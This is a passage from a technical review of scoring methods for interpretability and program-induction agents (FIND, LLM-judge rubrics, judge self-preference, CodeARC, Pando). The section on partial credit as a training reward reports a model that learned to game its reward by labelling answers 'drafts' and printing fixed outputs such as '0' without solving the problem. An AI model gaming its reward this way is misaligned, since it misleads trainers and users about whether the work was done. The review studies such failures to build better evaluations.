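A simpler method is to show the judge the agent's description and the true one, without the examples. Schwettmann and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which could grade agreement in general but judged that "selective for inputs related to transportation" and "selective for inputs related to road transportation" described the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the version with the South American exception.

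They conclude that the three-choice test is more sensitive to small differences, because a researcher can design questions that isolate those differences. The method does allow this, but FIND picks its distractors at random. On a loose count, eight of the benchmark's other 139 single-topic entities are about transport, including aircraft, sailing and rail transport. Only about 11% of the questions about road transport would include one of these as a distractor. On the rest, "transportation" works as well as "road transportation". The broader description would score about 0.94, so the three-choice test as FIND runs it hardly separates the two descriptions either.

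Descriptions can also be too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" applies to every picture that activates the neuron, so it gets full marks from a score based only on those pictures. "Dog" never applies to a picture that leaves the neuron inactive, so it gets full marks from a score that penalizes only false alarms. A sound score should rank "pet" above both. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring rules by deleting half of the correct labels or adding wrong ones, and only five reliably detected both changes.

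A three-choice test with random distractors would have trouble detecting either error. Given the options "cat", "skiing" and "GPU", a judge will choose "cat" whether the description is "animal", "pet" or "dog".

This leaves little room to tell good agents apart. On entities, GPT-4 scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 when they chose all their own inputs. When Schwettmann and colleagues started the agents off with ten words, two of them related to the topic, GPT-4 rose to 0.89 and GPT-3.5 to 0.88. GPT-4 also scored 0.89 when it only described the results for those ten words, without running its own experiments. The three methods may be equally good on entities, or, if "transportation" scores 0.94 when the truth is "road transportation", they could differ a lot in precision without much effect on their scores. The same three methods were easy to tell apart on relations, where they scored 0.92,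 0.68 and 0.74.

### Choosing closer distractors

Researchers can easily write harder questions with a planted function because they can run it on any distractor they are considering. When GPT-4 investigated the road-transport entity, the function returned 0.976 for "bus", 0.0004 for "boat" and 0.001 for "helicopter", which makes "boat" and "helicopter" good distractors. A judge choosing among these three words would pick "bus" if the description were "road transportation", but would have to guess if it were "transportation". The broader description's score would drop from about 0.94 to one third.

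"Bicycle" would be a poor distractor because the function returned 0.41 for it. Without checking the function's output for distractors, someone might write a question with two defensible answers and penalize the agent for choosing the one not marked correct.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025), which scores the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers, found that slightly closer distractors made such a test harder. It replaced the original wrong options in a question set with ones that a language model wrote to be plausible but incorrect, which raised the average similarity to the right answer only from 0.424 to 0.468.

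Harder distractors can also change which method looks best, so an easy test may not rank methods correctly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two ways of training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The score is the chance that the predictor rates an activating text above an inactive one (the distractor), so guessing earns 0.5. In one comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard training method scored 0.586 and the new one 0.699 with random distractors. With distractors that activated a similar feature, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.625 and 0.621. On Llama-3.1-8B the standard method was ahead, and when Qwen wrote the descriptions, its lead grew from 0.093 with random distractors to 0.181 with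 the harder ones.

Asking which word activates a function can't reveal errors about how strongly the function responds. FIND's entities return a number, and an agent might correctly report that the road-transport function responds to bicycles about half as strongly as to buses. The agent would get no credit for this, and no penalty for reporting the opposite. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of error with 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and a near-miss that reversed which of two active scenes had the stronger response. A scoring method that tracked strength was much better than yes-or-no detection at ranking the correct explanation higher, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, with credit for ties. A three-choice test could cover strength by offering "bus above bicycle" and "bicycle above bus" as options.

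Making every distractor close would bring back the main fault of exact match. If the options for the string function were "flppa", "elppa" and "applf", an agent that had found the reversal but not the letter shift would lead the judge to "elppa" every time. It would score zero, worse than an agent that had found nothing and left the judge to guess. Reporting separate scores for random and close distractors is better, since the first tests the general idea and the second tests the details. GPT-4's 0.82 on strings was measured with random distractors.

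## Black-box programs and formal languages: a judge that marks out of ten

A judge can also compare a description directly with the true rule, though Schwettmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed small differences when it did this for FIND. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison as its main score, marked out of ten.

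They gave agents three kinds of hidden system to work out. Each of 100 programs takes a list of whole numbers and does something with it, such as returning the third item. Each of 46 formal languages is a rule for generating strings. The language AⁿBⁿ, for example, contains AB, AABB and AAABBB but not AAB. The third system is an equation that economists use for how much someone values a basket of goods:

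$$U = \left(\sum_i a_i x_i^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $x_i$ is the quantity of good i, the weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and r controls how easily one good can replace another. The agent sees only which of two baskets has the higher U and has to infer the weights and r.

The main agent was GPT-4o. It either studied up to 100 random observations or started with ten and then chose its own queries for up to 50 rounds. Its scores stopped improving after about ten random observations, but they kept rising when it chose the queries.

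### Five points for simplicity

For programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o marks the agent's rule with these rubrics:

| Criterion | Programs | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Generates the true examples | not used | 3 |
| Matches the true rule | 5 | 5 |
| Simple, with no unused parts | 5 | 2, or 0 if the rule is completely wrong |

To earn the five points for correctness, the agent's program has to implement the true program and "manipulate the variables in the same way", but it can be written in any programming language. For formal languages, the three points for examples depend on the share of examples that the agent's rule generates.

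The program rubric can give a wrong answer the same mark as a right one. Suppose the hidden program returns the third item of a list. One agent answers "return the first item", which gets zero for correctness but five for simplicity. Another answers "add up the list, ignore the total and return the third item", which gets five for correctness and, from a strict judge, zero for simplicity. Both score 5, although the second answer always gives the right output and the first almost never does. If the judge also takes off a point because it decides that the unnecessary addition changes how the program handles its variables, the wrong answer scores higher.

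The language rubric mostly prevents this. If the truth is AⁿBⁿ, the answer "some As followed by some Bs" generates all the examples and is simple, so it can get 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. A correct but cluttered rule gets 3 + 5 + 0 = 8. A vague rule can still get three points, because the criterion for generating the examples doesn't penalize a rule for also generating strings it shouldn't. For instance, "any string of As and Bs" generates every example of every language that uses those two letters.

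The judge was sometimes harsher than its rubric. For the third-item program, GPT-4o once answered that the program sorts the list and then returns the third item. Geng and colleagues print this as an example of a failure, which they define as a mark below 2. A literal reading of the rubric could give the answer three or four points for simplicity, because it is short and has only one unnecessary step. The low mark is still reasonable, because the answer contradicts 18 of the 30 observations printed with the example, all of which the agent had already seen (calculated for this report). Of the 12 inputs for which it gives the right output, five are lists too short to have a third item.

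Because Geng and colleagues drew their examples from the lowest marks, other wrong answers may well have kept their simplicity points.

### Does simplicity decide which strategy wins?

Geng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing queries. In three of them, the agent paused every five queries to reason about what it had seen. The table gives the average score for each way, apparently out of 100.

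| Strategy | Programs | Languages | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query without pausing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| Describe the current hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Write the hypothesis as a Python program | 19.2 | 22.8 | **39.9** |
| Analyse the data freely, then query | **50.8** | **34.7** | 38.0 |

An agent whose programs were all wrong but all simple could score 50 under the rubric, so the best strategy's 50.8 can't be used to work out how many programs it got right. The ranking is also fragile, because the top three program scores lie within 7.4 points of one another. If free analysis produced slightly simpler answers, averaging 0.8 of a mark more for simplicity, that alone would account for its lead over not pausing.

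Simplicity could even explain why writing Python scored poorly. Agents that think in code may write longer answers with extra checks, and the rubric gives 50 of its 100 points for brevity. Geng and colleagues conclude instead that this kind of structured reasoning doesn't help with reverse engineering. They may be right, since the strategy also came last on languages, where simplicity counts for much less. Publishing the correctness and simplicity marks separately would settle the question, and the judge is already prompted to explain each mark.

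Comparing columns is even riskier. The gap between 50.8 on programs and 34.7 on languages could mean that programs are easier, or just that their rubric penalizes simple mistakes less.

### A wrong equation that scores 0.85

For the equation, Geng and colleagues replace the judge with 1 minus the root-mean-square error of the parameters. In one of their printed failures, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and r was 0.4. GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r = 0.5. Every parameter is wrong, but taking the five together the score is

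$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}{5}} = 0.852$$

An agent that ignored the data and answered 0.25 for every weight and 0.5 for r would score 0.859. A score near 0.85 is therefore close to chance for this equation.

The paper's appendix also has a judge's rubric for the equation, which gives two points for r, six for the share of weights that are exactly right, one for having the right number of weights and making them add up to 1, and one for simplicity. Both answers would get 2 out of 10, from the last two items alone. The equation scores in the strategy table probably come from this rubric. If the 38 in that table meant 1 minus the error, the typical error would be about 0.62, which is near the worst possible for weights and an r between 0 and 1.

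Comparing the equations' choices doesn't separate the two answers either. On the six pairs of baskets printed with this example, GPT-4o's equation and the uninformed one each match the true equation on five and miss the same one. Six pairs are too few to say much, but almost any set of weights gives the right choice when two baskets differ mainly in total quantity. A better test would use pairs on which plausible equations disagree.

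### Stating a rule and predicting outputs

Geng and colleagues call the judge's mark a descriptive evaluation. In an appendix, they compare it with a functional evaluation, in which the model uses the observations to predict outputs for held-out inputs and is scored on the share it gets right. They drew 20 random test cases for each language and equation, and used existing test cases for the programs.

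Despite the name, this differs from FIND's execution score because the model never has to state a rule and nobody runs one. An agent could find the right rule but apply it incorrectly, or predict well by analogy with earlier examples and have no rule to report. Guessing also gets about half of the basket comparisons right, but scores little on the weights.

For programs, the two scores followed similar trends as the hidden rules became more complex. The scores diverged for languages between the middle and highest levels of complexity, and for equations with two to four goods. Geng and colleagues plot these results without giving the values. They break them down by complexity, not by model or strategy, so it is unclear whether functional evaluation would change the ranking of the four strategies. Running each strategy's final answers on the same held-out inputs would test this more directly,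 and for programs this would require little more than translating pseudocode into code.

### When the judge and the agent are the same model

The agent was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the judge was the May 2024 version. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so the judge's marks may be too high.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models favored their own answers, and the bias appeared both with and without a grading rubric.

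Those judges had no reference answer. Having one should help, because it gives the judge something definite to check, but definite criteria don't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges yes-or-no questions that a computer could verify, such as whether a program passes a particular test. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but its rate of wrongly passing a failed test was 20 times as high for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. Part of the reason could be that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. However, when programs were grouped into four bands by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of them and fell to zero only in the easiest. Most of the judges had much smaller ratios. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favored other models from their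 own family, which is the pairing of judge and model in Geng and colleagues' study.

Neither study tested GPT-4o as a judge, so the size of its bias is uncertain, but any bias would affect some of Geng and colleagues' results more than others. The strategy comparison is fairly safe because GPT-4o wrote all the answers. Geng and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Bayesian algorithms, which start with a set of possible rules and update their probabilities after each observation. The algorithms pulled ahead as observations accumulated, and a judge that favoured GPT-4o would have made that lead look smaller. GPT-4o's lead on programs and languages when there were few observations is less secure.

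The comparison between model families is the most vulnerable to self-preference in the judge. Geng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did not significantly outperform GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A GPT-4o judge that favoured GPT-4o's answers could have hidden a modest advantage for DeepSeek-R1 over GPT-4o. One easy precaution is to rewrite every answer in the same style before marking it, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found reduces self-preference.

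### Vague answers and surprising truths

The evidence on judges' leniency is mixed. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite with legal questions that had an official answer. The judge passed only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, and failed 15% of those they considered right. Some of the answers it rejected were true but underspecified. Whether rejecting them was an error depends on how the human graders treat vague answers. Human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), for instance, had to mark "December" wrong if the reference was "December 20". Geng and colleagues' rubrics don't cover rules that are true but too general, so the judge has to decide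 how to score them.

That decision can change which model looks best. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scored two models on spotting answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any objection to the answer counted, Gemma scored 76% and Qwen2.5-14B 62%. When the model had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason, Qwen led by 33% to 24%. The strict scores are uncertain because the automatic scorer agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies. Still, both models' scores fell to about half or less, which means many of their objections had little to do with the actual fault.

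A judge may also overrule a surprising reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to mark against the given reference. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level. Judges often marked answers as wrong even when they matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

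This is a danger for planted functions, which researchers often make strange on purpose. A judge might not accept a true description saying that a function returns "undefined" for the capital of Peru, because the real answer is Lima. Geng and colleagues' programs and languages are less vulnerable, since nobody has prior beliefs about what an arbitrary list program should do.

### Changing the prompt or the judge

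Geng and colleagues put all their criteria in one prompt, in a fixed order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges and found that moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average mark by up to 0.80 on a five-point scale. In a separate test, changing the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Averaging over a few random orders helps. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

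Asking the same judge repeatedly is much less useful because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took a majority vote of five answers from one small model, which raised the model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. No single judge was best on all four of their datasets, so a judge that did well on one kind of answer may be a poor choice for another.

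*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, takes the median mark of three judges from different developers. It also has them mark three control answers: the true solution, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. The second control would be especially useful for the program rubric. There, the control answer would be the code of a different hidden program, which is clean and simple but wrong, and its average mark would show how many simplicity points a wrong answer keeps.

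### A checklist instead of a mark out of ten

A judge can also answer a list of yes-or-no questions about what the explanation got right. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade write-ups by people and agents who had reverse-engineered software. GPT-5.1 decided whether each write-up demonstrated each of seven points of understanding and gave a confidence score for each decision. The total is the number of points demonstrated, with no bonus for brevity.

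Doria and colleagues calibrated the confidence scores on human write-ups that experts had labelled. When the judge's confidence was above 0.93, its precision on held-out write-ups was 96.45%. Agents may write differently from people, so they also audited 200 of the 4,410 decisions about agents' work. Three annotators agreed substantially with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The judge matched their consensus on 94.5% of the audited decisions, and on 96.6% of those it made with high confidence.

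With an error rate of 5.5% per decision, about a third of write-ups would have at least one of their seven points marked wrongly if the errors were independent. That is tolerable for comparing averages over many write-ups, but not for comparing two write-ups with similar scores. The audit sample covered both challenges and included commercial and open-weight agents, but Doria and colleagues didn't stratify it by developer, so it gives little evidence about whether GPT-5.1 favours other OpenAI models.

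A checklist makes disagreements easier to trace than a mark out of ten does, because an annotator can see which point the judge got wrong. But somebody has to write a new list for each hidden system, and the list can reward hedging. If the questions cover only what is true of the system, an agent can add false claims without losing points. For the third-item program, "it returns the third item, or perhaps the third smallest" could pass a question about whether the answer mentions the third item. The list would need another question about whether the answer commits to that rule.

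## CodeARC: searching for an input that proves the program wrong

A judge or a handful of test inputs can miss a small difference between the agent's rule and the true one. The scorer in *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to construct an input on which the agent's program and the hidden function disagree, and fails the program if it finds one.

The benchmark contains 1,114 Python functions from three existing collections of programming exercises. They average about ten lines, and the longest has 74. The agent starts with ten example inputs, written by GPT-4o, and the hidden function's outputs for them. It can query 20 more inputs of its choice and submit up to two programs. If the first program fails, the agent sees the counterexample and can revise its answer. The success rate is the share of functions for which the search finds no counterexample to the agent's final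 program.

In one published run, the hidden function checks whether all the items in a list are different. The agent wrote a program that compares every pair of items, and the program matched all 20 examples it had seen. The search then found the list [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]]. The agent's program returns "False" because [5, 6] appears twice, but the hidden function crashes because it turns the list into a Python set, which can't contain lists. The agent learned only that the hidden function raised an error on this input and its own program didn't. It worked out why, switched to a set and passed.

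It's debatable whether the first program should have failed. "Checks for duplicates" correctly describes the function's purpose, and whoever wrote the function may never have thought about lists inside lists. But somebody who wants to know what the code does should be told about the crash. CodeARC scores programs on behavior rather than purpose, so an odd input counts as much as a common one.

### How the search works

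Wei and colleagues use two search tools. One, Pynguin, generates tests automatically without a language model. The other, Mokav (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024), gives a language model both programs, an input on which they agree, and any values that a variable takes in one program but not in the other. The model proposes new inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them. If the outputs still agree, Mokav prompts the model again with that result, for up to ten rounds by default.

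In one example, two programs decide whether sticks of given lengths can form a triangle. Both print "TRIANGLE" for the lengths 4, 2, 1 and 3. Mokav found that the lengths 5, 2, 1 and 3 make one print "SEGMENT" and the other "SIGMENT". Random tests would expose this spelling mistake only if they reached that line of the code.

Mokav needs to read the hidden function's source code, which the researchers have. With a real neural network, a scorer could still run the network and the agent's program side by side on many inputs, but it would have no readable code to guide the search.

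### Results for 18 models

Wei and colleagues ran the benchmark once with the functions' original names, such as "is_palindrome", and once with every function renamed "solution". The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Success, names shown | Success, names hidden | Examples used, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% | 20.3 |
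| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38.6% | 26.7% | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 4.8% | 29.3 |

o3-mini has the highest success rate in both versions and used the fewest examples. Lower down, the names affect the order. Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-4o mini by 29.2% to 26.1% with names and lost by 15.8% to 18.5% without them. The version with hidden names is the better test of an interpretability agent, since a name can give away the explanation before the agent has run an experiment.

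Wei and colleagues also checked how often the ten starting examples were enough to catch a mistake. Across both versions, 1,506 of the first programs that o3-mini wrote matched all ten, but the search found no counterexample for only 866 of them, so the other 42% were wrong. Ten-input tests like FIND's could miss mistakes too, although this comparison exaggerates the problem. The agent had seen these ten examples and wrote its program to fit them, whereas FIND's test strings are separate from the agent's experiments.

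### Why a pass isn't proof

One counterexample settles that two programs differ, but no general procedure can always tell when two programs are the same.

No procedure can always decide whether two functions are the same, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. For any program M, we can write a function Q that, given a number n, runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. We can write another function P that always returns 0. P and Q are the same function exactly when M never stops, so deciding whether they are the same would also decide whether M stops. Testing doesn't get around this, because even if P and Q agree up to n = 1,000,000, M might still stop at step 1,000,001.

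A pass in CodeARC means that the search found no difference between the two programs within its budget. CodeARC doesn't require a proof that they are equivalent, though many pairs are easy to prove equivalent, such as x + x and 2x on whole numbers.

The search misses some differences. Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of programs known to differ, and it found a distinguishing input for 81.7% of them. Pynguin found one for 4.9%. If CodeARC's search also missed 18.3% of wrong programs, only about 42% of o3-mini's answers would be correct, and another 11% would be wrong but pass.

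That miss rate can't apply to every model, because Llama-3.2-3B passed only 4.8% of the time overall. Mokav's test pairs were also unusually similar, because each was two attempts at one problem by the same programmer. A weak model's wrong programs probably fail in obvious ways, while a strong model's mistakes are more likely to involve rare inputs. If so, false passes raise the strongest models' scores most. This probably wouldn't change which model ranks first, but it could make its lead look larger than it is.

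### The newest results

Wei and colleagues' own leaderboard lists only the original 18 models, the best of which dates from early 2025. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, November 2026) reports results for six small open models. It compares CodeARC's standard agent, which chooses its own queries, with an algorithm that chooses queries for it.

The algorithm has the model write 64 candidate programs and runs them on 64 sample inputs. It groups the programs that give identical outputs, then queries the hidden function on the input whose answer should best separate the groups. It discards every program that the answer contradicts, and has the model write more if too few remain. When one group holds more than half the probability, the algorithm submits a program from that group.

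| Model | Standard agent | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |

These figures are for hidden names and ten starting examples. Olmo3-7B moves from last place to second, and Ministral-8B falls from second to fifth. A CodeARC score therefore reflects both the model and its method of investigation. The standard agent had an advantage here because it could see a counterexample and try again, whereas the algorithm submitted once.

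Some of the gain comes simply from writing many programs. When Olmo3-7B started with one example, the standard agent solved about 6% of the functions. Writing 112 programs and submitting one from the largest group consistent with that example solved 16%, and the full algorithm solved 24%.

Scores from the two papers aren't fully comparable. Chan and Cotterell used only Mokav, with Qwen2.5-32B proposing the inputs. They describe their results as matching the originals, which is true for two of the three models in both papers. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 12.5% in their runs and 4.8% in the original. A weaker search could explain the higher score, but it would probably have raised the other two scores as well.

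Chan and Cotterell also calculate how much agreement on random inputs can guarantee. Suppose a program agrees with the hidden function on N random inputs, and the language model gave that program probability p before any queries. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The ln(1/p) term accounts for the number of candidate programs, since with enough of them one will match by luck. If p is 1%, agreement on 64 inputs guarantees with 95% confidence only that the program is wrong on at most 12% of inputs. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 760 inputs. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample, so a targeted search can still find an exception that random sampling would almost never reach.

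### All or nothing, or the fraction passed

CodeARC gives no credit for a nearly correct program, so the program that compared every pair of items would have scored zero if the agent had stopped there. As with FIND's string tests, scoring this way can produce a different winner than averaging the fraction of tests passed.

Suppose one agent writes perfect programs for half the functions and useless ones for the rest, while another writes programs that are correct on 90% of inputs for every function. The table shows their expected scores, assuming that every method catches the useless programs.

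| Score | Half perfect, half useless | 90% right on every function |
|---|---|---|
| Average fraction of tests passed | 0.50 | **0.90** |
| Passes all of 5 random tests | 0.50 | **0.59** |
| Passes all of 10 random tests | **0.50** | 0.35 |
| Passes all of 50 random tests | **0.50** | 0.005 |
| Survives a search that catches 81.7% of wrong programs | **0.50** | 0.18 |

Even with an all-or-nothing rule, the winner depends on the number of tests, and it changes between six and seven tests. Fifty random tests also do better here than a search with Mokav's success rate, because they are very likely to hit an error that affects a tenth of inputs. If the error affected one input in 10,000, fifty random tests would miss it 99.5% of the time. It makes sense to run random tests first, which take little compute, and search only for differences that they miss.

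If every function had an exception covering a tenth of its inputs, the second agent could have missed every exception. The first agent's perfect programs would then be more useful, provided somebody could tell which half of its programs were perfect. Wei and colleagues don't report the fraction of inputs each program got right, so it is unclear whether that score would rank their models differently. Publishing it beside the pass rate would show how many of the failed programs were nearly correct.

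Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, use the fraction differently. Their benchmark has 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, circuits and mechanical systems. In most of the tasks, as in Geng and colleagues' functional evaluation, the model predicts outputs for unseen inputs instead of stating a rule. But here it is told after each prediction whether it was correct, so it can keep learning during the test.

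The score therefore depends partly on what the model learns while being scored and on the number of attempts. A second attempt guarantees a right answer to a yes-or-no question, and with three options it raises the chance of guessing correctly from one third to two thirds. OpenAI's o3 ranked first on five of the six task types with ten turns of exploration and one attempt per question, but on only four with twenty turns and two attempts. Yin and colleagues changed both settings together, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

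### Partial credit as a training reward

When researchers train a model on a score, it learns to pursue any credit that is easy to earn. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from training a small model, Qwen 3 4B, to solve programming problems in the language Lua. The model had to write code from a description rather than explain a hidden function, but the scorer ran the code in much the same way. The usual reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In two experimental runs, a program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer received 0.2 instead of 0.

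| Reward | Held-out problems from the same source | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With 0.2 for running, run 1 | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With 0.2 for running, run 2 | 15.6% | 20.2% |

These figures count only fully correct solutions. During training, the amount the model received from the 0.2 reward rose faster than the amount it received from solving problems. It often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the question and printed a fixed output, such as "0".

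Printing "0" can earn more reward than trying to solve the problem. Suppose that on a hard problem the model's honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, run but give a wrong answer 45% of the time, and crash or time out otherwise. They earn 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. The training method makes this worse because it compares 32 programs for each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If none of the 32 is correct, an all-or-nothing reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With the extra 0.2 for running, the model learns to write more programs like the ones that ran.

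The drop on the separate benchmark is less certain, because two other runs with the all-or-nothing reward and the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6% there. The drop on held-out problems is much larger, and the fixed answers make the cause fairly clear.

A reward that rises with the number of correct outputs should be harder to exploit in this way. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project by Tey and Jiang, used such a reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as an interpretability agent. The agent had up to five turns to query a hidden program and write Python code that reproduced it. Its reward was the fraction of test cases that its final code matched. On 11 programs outside the training set, the average fraction matched rose from 0.28 to 0.61, and the score improved on every program.

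By CodeARC's standard, however, the agent solved none of the 11 programs before or after training. Its best score was 0.94, on a program that maps months to seasons. This all-or-nothing standard is fair, but it hides real progress. On a program that converts marks to grades, for example, the models tended to find the right structure but put a boundary at 90 instead of 93.

Other partial scores may mean less. On a program that counts characters, the trained agent scored 0.69. A different, untrained model also scored exactly 0.69 on that program when Tey and Jiang gave it 10, 25 or 50 examples. This may be because a very simple program, perhaps one that always returns the same value, matches 69% of the cases. Tey and Jiang don't report what the best constant answer would score. Subtracting that score from the reward would stop a model from earning reward by finding the most common output.

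The choice of test cases matters too. In a second experiment, Tey and Jiang gave a smaller model 100 input-output pairs and trained it to write matching code. They say in one place that the reward used held-out cases, but when describing the training they say it used the 100 cases in the prompt. A model could earn full marks on those by storing the answers in a table. The final evaluation did use 100 held-out cases, on which such a table would do badly, and the average score was 0.91.

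Partial scores are hard to avoid for explanations of real language models. Tey and Jiang asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick its favourite of two numbers, and the program "return the second number" matched 72% of its choices. They also recovered a rule for when it recommends buying a house, based on price, floor area and distance from a school, which matched 87% of held-out answers. An all-or-nothing score would reject both rules. The first is clearly better than random picking, which would match 50% of the choices, but the second is hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini answered "no".

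## Pando: predicting decisions and naming the right fields

A rule can predict most of a model's decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations on how many decisions a rule predicts and whether it names the information those decisions depend on.

Pando uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions. A third of the models decide whether to buy a car, a third whether to watch a film, and a third whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten labelled fields. For a car these are brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses only one to four of the ten.

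A one-field rule might be "buy if the car does at most 32 miles per gallon". Rules with more fields are decision trees, in which the answer to a question about one field leads to a question about another. A four-field tree has 15 questions and 16 endpoints, each marked yes or no. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

One third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and another third learned to cite unrelated fields. The other 240 learned to answer yes or no without an explanation. Results below are for these 240 unless stated otherwise.

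### From a tool's output to an accuracy score

GPT-5.1 reads ten random inputs, the model's decisions on them, and one interpretability tool's output for the same inputs, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 held-out inputs. Accuracy is the share of GPT-4.1's answers that match the model's decisions. Unlike the agents in FIND and CodeARC, GPT-5.1 can't choose its own experiments.

The accuracy therefore depends on the tool, the writer and the reader. In one printed example, the true fields were colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and the tool gave those three the highest average scores. But GPT-5.1 left out horsepower and wrote that the model outputs yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. This rule scored 75%.

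The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed. That wording came from an automated search for better agents. The standard prompt has a similar bias, since it asks for a concise rule and invokes Occam's razor.

The reader, GPT-4.1, could add its own mistakes because it has to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, which is easy for a rule about one field but harder for a tree with 15 questions. Giving it the true trees would show how many points these mistakes take off the score.

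Every tool has the same writer and reader, so the comparison between tools is fairer than the absolute scores. Still, some outputs are much easier to use than others. The best tool, relevance patching, estimates how much each field contributes to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". GPT-5.1 gets those estimates with a note that important fields are more likely to be in the rule. Circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence the answer, produces so much text that Zhong and colleagues cut it to about 200,000 tokens. A low score for circuit tracing could mean either that its output contained nothing useful or that GPT-5.1 couldn't find the useful part.

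Zhong and colleagues partly separate these possibilities by testing some of the tools' raw scores, without a writer or reader. For each car field, they compared its scores between models that use the field and models that don't. A relevance patching score was higher in the models that use the field about 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. Scores from sparse autoencoders were at chance, so a better writer probably wouldn't have made them useful. This test didn't include circuit tracing.

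### Scoring the fields

The second score, field F1, needs no reader. It combines precision, the share of named fields that are right, with recall, the share of true fields that the rule names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the true rule uses three fields and the agent names four, two of them correctly. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3, so

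$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.667}{0.5 + 0.667} = 0.57$$

Naming only the two correct fields would raise precision to 1 and F1 to 0.8, the same scores the rule about white cars with front-wheel drive would get.

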